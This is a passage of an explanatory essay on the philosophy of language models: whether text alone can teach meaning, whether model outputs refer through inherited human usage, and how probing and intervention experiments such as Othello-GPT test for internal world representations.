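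Bender and Koller also point to two studies of BERT, a Google model from 2018. In one, BERT did surprisingly well on a test of arguments until the experimenters added negated versions of the questions, which made the words that had hinted at the right answer equally common among right and wrong answers. Its score then fell to chance. The other tested whether BERT could tell if one sentence follows from another, and BERT relied on the words they shared. By that rule, "The judge near the lawyer slept" implies "The lawyer slept", since the second sentence appears whole inside the first. On examples designed so that this rule gives the wrong answer, BERT scored well below chance.

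In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the original "stochastic parrots" passage, Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy increasingly contested and notes that two of the paper's authors, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, published updates on it in 2026. In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (May 2026), Bender calls the phrase a description, not an empirical hypothesis. She says that new output is still a remix and that models that handle both images and text may understand in a very thin sense.

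If "stochastic parrot" is only a description, test scores can neither refute nor support it. Yet "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) treated BERT's failures as showing that no understanding was taking place. The paper also denied that a model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". Researchers can check that claim, as they have done with a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Bender and colleagues inferred it from what the training data lacked, which is close to the redescription fallacy. Their claim about meaning is safer because it follows from a definition of meaning, which no experiment on the inside of a model can overturn.

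Bender's concession about images is consistent with the 2020 argument, because a photograph of a dog is something outside language. Most leading models now accept images as input, so if pairing words with pictures gives even a limited understanding, those models have some, and the remaining dispute is over how much.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

A 2022 survey cited by Van Duijn and colleagues found that people who work on language processing were divided, with about half agreeing that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

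Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a view on which a system could learn what words mean from text alone. They object that the octopus argument assumes words get their meaning from reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. Many words don't stand for a thing, yet people understand them. Examples are "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which describes something that could not exist.

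Even for ordinary objects, it is hard to explain a word's meaning by the examples people have seen. You could recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house for posting enormous parcels, or one that intelligent ants made out of scent, though you have never come across any of these. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that people call something a stamp, very roughly, if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. The meaning of "stamp" then lies in its connections with paying, letters and delivery. When credit cards appeared, people knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them. Philosophers call the view that a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts conceptual role semantics.

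Text could teach such roles because people's concepts shaped the text, just as astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs. A learner can sometimes recover what its data leaves out, and it is hard to judge by reasoning alone when this will happen.

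They don't claim that language models have everything people have. Reference is one optional part of a concept's role, and the octopus does lack something, such as what a coconut looks like. But people knew what water was before they knew it was H₂O, and chemistry added to a concept that already had meaning. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and cameras or a body would give a model more of it. Defenders of language models sometimes overlook that the theory alone can't show that a model grasps a concept. If meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another, researchers have to examine those states to find out.

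One objection is that a word's relations to other words are only part of its role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inference-based theories of meaning require some contact with the world. The word "cat" has to connect with the experience of seeing a cat and with what people then do. Someone who could recite every fact about cats but put out cat food for the dog would be missing part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill can mostly agree, since they allow that perception and action may be necessary for the richest understanding.

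A harder problem, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is that a pattern of relations fits more than one interpretation. Their example is the word "and", which should be the easiest case for conceptual role, since its meaning seems to lie entirely in how it combines sentences. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, and false otherwise. An electronic component called an AND gate has the same pattern.

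| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low voltage | low voltage | low voltage |
| low voltage | high voltage | low voltage |
| high voltage | low voltage | low voltage |
| high voltage | high voltage | high voltage |

Suppose an electronic component outputs high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If an engineer reads high voltage as "true", the component computes "and". If the engineer reads high voltage as "false", it computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. The component might also just switch on a lamp, with its voltages representing neither true nor false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore argue that a model that uses "and" in the right pattern expresses "and" only if the expressions it joins already have content. They think these expressions have none because, in their view, content requires intentions that models lack.

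They make a related point with an imaginary language, English*, which has the grammar of English but completely different meanings. If the training text had the same statistics in both languages, a model trained on English* would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, so it could hardly be sensitive to what the words mean.

It is difficult to change what words mean without changing the text, because people choose words for their meanings. If "coconut" meant bear, nobody would write that coconuts fall off trees and float, and a model would detect the difference. Only a very systematic reinterpretation, like swapping "true" with "false" and "and" with "or" throughout, could leave the text unchanged. Hattiangadi and Schoubye show that relations among words may leave several interpretations open, but how many is a separate and partly mathematical question.

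### When text fixes meaning and when it doesn't

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill et al., 2021) formalized the Java case. Programmers often write tests into their code, such as a line asserting that x equals 3, and these assertions are normally true. Bender and Koller had conceded that such tests provide partial grounding, at least for a learner built to interpret them. Merrill and colleagues asked how much a learner could work out from such assertions alone. They gave it more help than real code would, by letting it check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always giving it the correct answer.

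The paper's first theorem covers languages in which each expression has the same value wherever it appears. In such a language, the learner can use a finite number of questions to give each expression a label, so that two expressions get the same label exactly when they have the same value.

Arithmetic is such a language. To label "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", so "8" becomes the label. "4+4" also gets the label "8", while "3+4" gets "7". The learner can now sort every sum correctly, but it has never encountered eight of anything. Piantadosi and Hill disagree with Bender and Koller about whether it knows what "8" means.

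The second theorem shows that the method can fail for languages in which an expression's value can change with its context. Suppose programs in a language compare numbers with a secret number M, which may be infinite. The learner wants to know whether "n is less than M" always has the same value as "true". It asks about n = 10, n = 5,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case the answer for n = 1,000,001 would be no. However many times the answer is yes, the learner can't rule out a no for some larger number.

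This proves that assertions do not always fix meaning, but it has less bearing on the octopus than it may seem to. A person with a camera and a body who could only ask these questions would be stuck too, because the learner lacks the value of M, not contact with the physical world. The result also depends on requiring perfection for numbers of any size. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can keep halving the range. For numbers up to a million, about 20 questions are enough. They suspect that natural language is harder still, since words such as "that" depend on the speaker's surroundings, but they do not claim to have proved anything about it.

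Experiments with real networks roughly follow the theory. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes training models built like GPT-2 and RoBERTa only on expressions from an artificial logic language. When each expression had the same value wherever it appeared, the models could evaluate and compare expressions consistently. When the experimenters removed that property and kept everything else the same, the models did substantially worse. This is reason for concern about learning meaning from English text, which is full of words like "it" and "here" that refer to different things in different contexts. However, the models tested were small and had none of the later stages of training.

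Meaning leaves traces in text besides assertions. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) studies entailment, the relation between two sentences when the second must be true if the first is. For example, "My sister has two cats" entails "My sister has a cat". A writer who avoids wasting words will rarely put the second sentence after the first. The paper proves that if all writers follow principles of this kind, the probabilities of a perfect next-token predictor are enough to determine which sentences entail which.

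*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tried a similar test on actual language models and found that their probabilities revealed entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. People often write down what already follows from what they have written, for example to explain it. Text therefore carries information about entailment, and models pick some of it up, even though real writers don't behave as the proof assumed.

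### Matching words with colours, places and pictures

Researchers can also test how much text captures about the world by comparing the arrangement of words inside a model with the arrangement of the things they stand for. Models represent words as vectors, so researchers can measure the distance between two words. If "red" is near "orange" and far from "blue", and the colours themselves are spaced the same way, the model has learned something about colour from text.

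Suppose a learner who knows the months only from reading has to label the twelve blank segments of a wheel with their names. There are 479,001,600 ways to do it. The learner knows from text what order the months come in and that December leads back to January, which leaves only 24 ways, because the year could start at any segment and run in either direction. If somebody points out January, two ways remain, and pointing out February as well leaves one. Without knowing the order, the learner would need to have eleven months pointed out.

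If the segments differ in size according to the number of days in each month, the learner can label the whole wheel without any pointing. February is the only month with 28 days, and the month two segments away is April, with 30 days, in one direction and December, with 31, in the other. An asymmetrical domain like this may leave only one interpretation that fits, whereas a symmetrical one leaves some open, as with the AND gate.

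Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared the arrangement of colour words in models trained on text with a standard map of the differences people see between colours. The two arrangements matched to a significant degree, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested the pointing step. They showed GPT-3 and smaller models a few written examples that paired words with positions in a small grid, or with the numerical codes for colours, and then asked about words that were not in the examples. A model might see which position went with "left" and have to find "right". The largest model often succeeded. Because the models could have memorised colour codes from the web, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, which keeps the relations among the colours but makes memorised codes useless. When they instead paired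 words and colours at random, which removed the relations too, the models did much worse. A few examples were enough because the models already had most of the structure. This is Harnad's zebra example on a larger scale, although the "world" here was itself a string of numbers.

The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard makes a stronger claim. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's summary, he holds that language models represent meanings by arranging their vectors in nearly the same shape as the arrangements found in other languages, in perception and in physical space. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the AND gate example applies here too, since two things can have the same shape without one being about the other.

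More recent work compares networks that were trained separately, which comes close to the case of the unlinked text and photographs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, then checked whether the same items ended up close together in both. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, of the ten captions a language model placed nearest to a given caption, one or two on average belonged to the ten pictures a vision model placed nearest to the matching picture. Among a thousand or so items, chance would give a score of about 0.01, so the match is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether to call it strong.

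*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that different models can have similar geometries even though they respond to different properties of their input. One network might group lemons with bananas because both are yellow, and another because shops sell them together. To find out whether a model uses its arrangement of colours as information about colour, researchers have to change the arrangement and see what happens to the output.

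### What each side has to give up

The sceptical argument depends on two premises: that meaning includes a link to something outside language, and that text contains too little information for a learner to recover that link. Anyone who thinks a model can learn meaning from text alone has to reject at least one of them.

If we reject the first premise and say that the meaning of "coconut" consists of its relations to other concepts, a system could grasp a good part of that meaning and still be unable to pick a coconut out of a row of fruit. Piantadosi and Hill accept this. Rejecting the second premise means assuming that most of the world resembles the wheel with unequal months. The colour studies support this assumption for colour, but the low scores for pictures suggest that nobody should extend it to everything yet. Some philosophers avoid both problems by arguing that a speaker can borrow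 the link between words and things from other people.

By 2020, researchers had built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate text in each, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their sceptical conclusion. Alternatively, they suggested, accurate translation might not require understanding.

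But Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example that complicates this answer. Translating "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French requires knowing who "they" are, because the French pronoun for the police is feminine. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are probably the protesters, who need a different pronoun. Bender writes that surface patterns can approximate the right choice, but that making it correctly in general requires understanding the text and knowing something about the society it describes.

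If a system trained on text reliably makes such choices in sentences nobody has written before, a sceptic can say that surface patterns can achieve more than anyone thought, and give up the idea that this kind of performance requires understanding. Alternatively, the sceptic can keep that idea and give up the claim that the system understands nothing. Searle would take the first option. That option is harder for someone who has used a model's mistakes as evidence that it doesn't understand, because its successes ought to count as evidence too.

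### Does understanding require experience?

Some people, like Tom in the dispute over the banker joke, would not be persuaded by any of this, because they think that only a conscious being can understand. Searle came to hold a version of this view, on which a state is a genuine thought about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Ordinary life offers some support for the view. If two people listen to the same news broadcast in French and only one of them knows French, their experiences are very different, and it is natural to call the difference understanding.

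Those who deny that understanding requires conscious experience point out that a person can have either one without the other. A student feels that the proof has finally clicked and then can't do the next exercise, so the experience isn't sufficient for understanding. A driver slows down for a school sign and a minute later has no memory of having read it. If the driver understood the sign, a vivid experience of grasping it isn't necessary either. Defenders can reply that the driver was at least a conscious being who could have attended to the sign. This saves the view, but it now requires only that whatever understands be a conscious being, not that each act of understanding come with an experience.

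Under Tom's requirement, we can't test whether a system understands words, at least until there is an agreed way to detect consciousness. But dropping the requirement makes words like "itch" difficult to account for. A model can describe what causes an itch, predict that someone who has one will scratch, and recommend a cream. Most people would say that someone who could do all this but had never itched was missing part of what the word means, which is hard to explain if experience has nothing to do with understanding.

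## Do the words a model produces refer to anything?

Someone who has never itched may be missing part of what "itch" means, but can still write a true sentence about another person's itch. People can therefore refer to things they don't fully understand, and models may be able to as well. When a model writes "Paris has two million inhabitants", the sentence might be about Paris even if the model knows little about the city. If the sentence isn't about anything, it can't be true or false, but people who rely on a chatbot's facts or correct its mistakes assume that its sentences are one or the other.

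Philosophers also distinguish what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. A photocopied page can contain the name of a city even though the photocopier isn't referring to any city. Most of the debate about models is about whether the words they produce refer to anything, rather than whether the models use them to refer.

### How a name can work without knowledge

On a traditional view, a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs. If that were right, it would be doubtful that names produced by a model with no beliefs, or badly confused ones, refer to anything. From the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that the view is wrong even for people.

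In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) give an example in Kripke's style. Luke, a logic student who has never heard of Peano, reads a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The article is wrong, because the proof was Gödel's. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The message is clearly a false statement about Peano, but on the traditional view it would be a true statement about Gödel, because Luke's one substantial belief about Peano fits only Gödel.

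In Kripke's alternative, the causal theory of reference, people first attach a name to something, as parents do when they name a baby. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and each new speaker's use refers to the same thing because a chain of earlier uses leads back to it. Luke's chain runs through the article and its writer to Peano. Putnam added that people often rely on experts to settle what their words refer to. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech, because "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, makes the general point that you won't find out what "Paris" is about by looking only at the speaker of "John is in Paris".

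### Can a model inherit reference from people?

Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's message with an identical sentence that ants happen to trace in the sand. The ants have said nothing about Peano, because no history connects their tracks with him. But if a model trained on the article Luke read and then produced the same sentence, its word "Peano" would have such a history. The grounding argument assumes that a model receives only the forms of words. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms have histories, and that a history can determine what a word refers to even for a user who has no access to it.

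If they are right, "coconut" in the octopus's messages may refer to coconuts, although the octopus couldn't pick one out. This doesn't contradict Bender and Koller's main claim, which was about what a system can learn from text.

Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's ability to refer with a name depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers that passes the name along. The main obstacle is a condition set by Kripke. Suppose someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The chain of uses leads back to the emperor, but the name now refers to the aardvark. Kripke therefore required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If a model has no intentions, it can't meet this condition.

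Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't determine by itself what the word refers to. The history of "water" leads back to H₂O, but everyone who has encountered H₂O has also encountered oxygen, so something else must explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. This is a good objection to the view that history alone determines reference, but a weaker one to the view that models inherit reference from people. People have already settled that "water" refers to the liquid, and a model would only need to inherit that reference.

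Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the intention needed to refer to something may be very slight, since a small child refers to people by name without thinking about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have even that slight an intention, but warn against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that models have no mental states and asks why speakers need an intention to use a name as others have used it. The intention rules out cases in which a speaker takes an existing name and breaks with its earlier use. People are free to do that, so when they learn a name, something has to make their use continue the old one. After that, Koch argues, they only need to avoid deciding to use it differently, since nobody forms a new intention every time they say "Obama". Developers build a model to use words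 as its training text uses them, and Koch thinks this design makes the model's use continue the earlier one, as the intention does for a person.

The philosopher Mitchell Green objected that models don't use words exactly as people do, because they process vectors, and a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replied that a model can continue a practice by a different mechanism, and that the causal theory never required speakers to recognise the things they name. A more serious worry is that a model is designed to continue patterns of words, which is not obviously the same as preserving what the words refer to.

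Jessica Pepp rejects Kripke's condition. According to Millière and Buckner, *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass a name on, because people sometimes refer involuntarily and children use names competently before they could plausibly have the required intention. The aardvark example is a problem for this account, because the owner also repeats a name. Pepp could answer that the owner does more than repeat it, since naming a pet attaches the name to something new.

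In the talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Words get one kind from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them, and they have the other as part of a language, whoever uses them. Pepp concludes that human speech has both kinds, while a model's output has only the second. According to Millière and Buckner, Emma Borg similarly holds that a model's words have their ordinary meanings because their use defers to the linguistic community, although the model lacks the "original intentionality" that agency or conscious understanding would need.

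Even if a model's words can inherit reference from its training text, not all of them can. Baggio and Murphy, replying to Mandelkern and Linzen, object that the causal theory covers only a narrow class of words and has trouble with "I" and "here". A thousand bloggers in the training text may have written "I live here", each referring to a different person and place, so a model that produces the sentence can't inherit a single referent for either word. Names and words for kinds of things, such as "Peano" and "beech", are much better candidates for inheritance.

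### Libraries, photocopiers and new names

Inherited reference fits the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries or printing presses, which passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) work out the account of meaning this view needs. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does every printed copy of it. Even if a page of the book falls into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, the word on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald call the copy's meaning derivative, because it depends on the meaning of the original.

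The difficulty is that models write new sentences rather than copying existing ones. Lederman and Mahowald approach it through simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a body of text. Each word has a derivative meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge the sentence meaningless, because the words came together by accident. Another program replaces the name in an existing sentence with a different one. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

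Grammatical structure isn't enough to give a sentence meaning. "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a language model also passes on the intelligibility of its training text, and would produce gibberish if it had trained on gibberish. Its new sentences can therefore have a derivative meaning in the same way as the sentence about Obama.

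A model's words could refer to Paris without the model understanding them, just as the words on a photocopy can refer to Paris although the photocopier understands nothing. Defenders of language models therefore can't refute the no-meaning claim just by showing that the words refer, because that claim is about what the words mean to the model.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state facts about them under the new name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have inherited the reference along with the name.

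The description doesn't quite establish who Marion Starlight is. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre, and the "famous pamphlet" that GPT-4 mentioned sounds more like one by Sieyès. If a person had set the riddle, the answer would be whoever that person had in mind. For a model, we have to say either that it had someone in mind or that the answer is whoever best fits the description.

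In a stronger version of the problem, the thing named is itself new. A model draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes the picture by those names. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models would pass this test and did not run it, but coding assistants now do something similar whenever they write and name a new function and later call it by that name.

The library view could survive if the new names borrowed their reference from human intentions somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places to look:

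- People who rate a model's answers might supply the intention during post-training, but they expect that base models could invent names too.
- Developers might supply it, as the maker of a thermometer intends its numbers to be temperatures. But two teams could build identical models for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful text.
- The user who asks for the new name might supply it, but the same request could come from a program that generates random prompts.
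- Readers might supply it. They find this the most promising option, although a reader would interpret words that the wind had blown into the sand in the same way, and those words mean nothing.

They conclude that it may be simpler to credit the model with an intention, at least for those who think a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Pepp proposes a more basic capacity to have a particular thing in mind, which doesn't require beliefs or intentions. Accepting either proposal means giving up the idea that a model is only a library.

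### The case that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these accounts. They argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see the cricket bat and would naturally take her to mean it, but most people would still judge her statement false, because she meant the animal. So the most sensible interpretation available to an audience doesn't determine what a speaker has said. They extend this to every word, since any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect it to one of them.

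The intentions they require can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. If the first concept leads her to say "bat", that is enough for her to mean the animal. They give several reasons why a model has nothing similar. Tokens often don't correspond to units of meaning, and the numbers a model processes could equally encode proteins or brain scans. The word "bat" gets the same vector in both senses. At every stage of training, they say, a model learns only to predict tokens.

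On their view, a model's text seems meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz meaning". When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers take the word to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be absurd. This explains how people can learn facts from text that, strictly speaking, has no meaning.

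The point about vectors holds only for the initial vector, before attention adjusts it to the context. If one internal state corresponds to the animal and another to the equipment, and the first leads the model to write "bat", the model has something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an implicit intention. Researchers can look for such states with probes and interventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that nothing connects the state to actual bats. This is the grounding problem again, and inherited reference is one proposed answer to it.

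Their objection about shared names is harder to dismiss. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name in a system's output refers to the main source of the information associated with that name in training. Suppose that for "Muhammad" this source is the boxer Muhammad Ali. When a bank's chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, "Muhammad" would then refer to the boxer. Any plausible account has to let the conversation override the training text. Koch's account allows this, because a chatbot can also pick up a name from the person it is talking to.

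### Would the same arguments count against people?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility. They use English*, their imaginary language with the same text statistics as English but different meanings. They argue that a system sensitive to intelligibility should respond to the change of meaning, and that a model would not.

But a photocopier would fail this test as well. If a page in English* has the same marks as a page in English, their photocopies will be identical, yet each will mean what the original's author meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. So a process can pass meaning on without being sensitive to it, and the question is whether a model preserves meaning when it recombines words as well as copying does.

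People would fail a version of the test too. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have said the same things about "water" and had no beliefs about its composition, yet one would have been talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. If it doesn't matter that neither could detect the difference, it is hard to see why it should matter that a model can't tell English from English*. The comparison is limited, because the people on both planets can see and drink the liquid, whereas a text-only model has no contact with anything its words are about.

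Another problem with the objections about tokens and numbers is that they would apply to people too. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea points out that no part of the process of neurons firing has intentions, yet people do. The nerve from a person's ear carries electrical pulses rather than words, much as a model receives numbers. A description of a system's smallest parts can't show that the whole lacks intentions.

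Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a person in something like a model's position. Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, doesn't know which kind of bat, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." They accept that the earlier speaker's intention determines what her report means, though they could say that Sita at least intends to defer to that speaker. They add that such cases are rare, but nearly every sentence a model produces might be like Sita's report.

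Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a person who is even more like a model. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with only a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to Izzy's brainwaves. In time Izzy learns to write "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Most people would accept that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. If so, learning only from text doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy also wants to get out, and a sceptic can say that having wants and intentions is what separates Izzy from a model. This is the part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case that the comparison with people doesn't refute, but it depends on their claim that models lack wants and intentions, which they haven't established.

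### What post-training could add

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether a model's internal states, rather than its words, can be about the world. As Millière and Buckner explain, many philosophers think a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If it represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. To count the response to a bee as a mistake, we need to say what the state is for. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, then it is for detecting flies.

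Training could play the role of evolution, but next-token prediction seems to select for matching the text rather than representing the world. If three in ten web pages that name Australia's capital wrongly said it was Sydney, an ideal base model would give "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 after "The capital of Australia is", and this would be perfectly correct by the standard of its training. If developers then reward "Canberra" and penalise "Sydney", however often each appears on the web, training favours internal states that lead to the right answer, and "Sydney" becomes a mistake. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training, particularly on human preferences, can in this way give internal states the function of representing the world.

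Human raters reward answers they believe, so if they share a false belief, training will reinforce it. A state's function might then be to match the raters' opinions rather than the facts, much like the frog's "fly or bee". Tasks with checkable results reduce this problem, since whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Lederman and Mahowald object that a base model's text seems just as meaningful as an assistant's, so post-training can't be what gives the text meaning. The two views are compatible if one is about the model's words and the other is about its internal states. A base model's word "Canberra" could inherit its reference from people, while the model has no internal state whose function is to represent Canberra accurately.

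Mollo and Millière also conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of connection to the world. A camera gives a model more information about its surroundings, but a model trained only to predict the next frame of a video would have the same problem as one trained only to predict text. Text already carries information about Australia, because people who know the country wrote some of it, so a model could meet Mollo and Millière's two conditions without a camera.

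The case that a text-only base model's words refer to anything rests mainly on inherited reference. When the model writes "It is raining in Paris", "Paris" may refer to the city, but the model was trained to match what people write, not to get the weather right. Mollo and Millière grant that next-token prediction alone may sometimes select for internal states about the world, though only in limited domains.

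An assistant with tools can look up the current weather in Paris from an online service. Its report then depends on instruments that took a reading there a few minutes ago, as well as on what people have written about the city. If its developers also rewarded accurate reports, it plausibly meets Mollo and Millière's conditions. The assistant may also create a file, name it "draft7" and edit it an hour later. Nobody had used that name for the file before, but the computer links the two, and if the assistant confuses "draft7" with "draft6" it will change the wrong file. A sceptic can object that the computer, not the model, provides the link, and that the assistant still has no intentions. But the assistant is no longer in the position of the octopus, which could learn about or affect things on land only through what A did.

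## Does a model build an internal representation of what its text describes?

Mollo and Millière argue that an internal state is about something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. Researchers can test both conditions in a network. The results bear on the claim that models only follow word statistics, because such a model would not need an internal record of what its text describes.

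### Two tests of a representation

Take "The keys to the cabinet __" again, where the verb has to be plural. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the subject as singular or plural. The researcher runs the model on thousands of sentences, records its vector at the blank each time, and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the vector alone whether the subject was plural. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score:

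score = w · x + b

Here x is the model's vector, w is a list of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in x by its weight, adds up the results and b, and answers "plural" if the score is above zero. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose this one had only two. If x is (2, 1), w is (2, −1) and b is 0, the score is 4 − 1 = 3, so the answer is "plural". A probe that also gets new sentences right shows that the model's vectors contain the information.

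A probe's success alone proves little. "Key" and "keys" are different tokens, so their vectors differ from the start, and even a network with random weights passes some of that difference along. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from other information in the vectors, even if the model never computed it.

The researcher therefore also needs to intervene on x. Subtracting 1.2 times w from x gives (−0.4, 2.2), which scores −3, so the probe now classifies it as "singular" although the sentence is the same. If the model switches from "are" to "is", it was using this information to choose the verb. If it still writes "are", the probe has probably found something the model doesn't use. The researcher should also try random changes of the same size, in case any disturbance would have the same effect.

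### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran both tests on a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly show the state of the board.

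Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. Each token was a square, such as E3, and the training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. The top prediction of a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for a version trained on a much smaller set of championship games and 93% for an untrained network.

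To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained it again without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. On a normal set of test games, the error rate was only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that this would be mysterious if the network worked like a look-up table, since the table would have had no entries for the missing games.

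They then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, little better than on an untrained network. A more powerful probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Its accuracy therefore depended partly on what the model had learned in training.

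For the intervention, the researchers adjusted the network's activity partway through its computation until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, for example E6 as black instead of white. They then let the network finish and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 for predictions made without the intervention. It averaged 0.06 on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach. This last result is hard to explain by memorization, because no game in the training data could have led to those boards.

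Kenneth Li compared the network to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two friends call out their Othello moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on its perch, arranged like the pieces on their board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The need for a complicated probe left room for doubt. Beckmann and Queloz describe a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model, which may contain no variable for the jet stream even though a well-informed classifier could find one in its data. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) answered much of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or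 white. This raised accuracy from about 75% to more than 99%. The network's format makes sense because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players when described this way.

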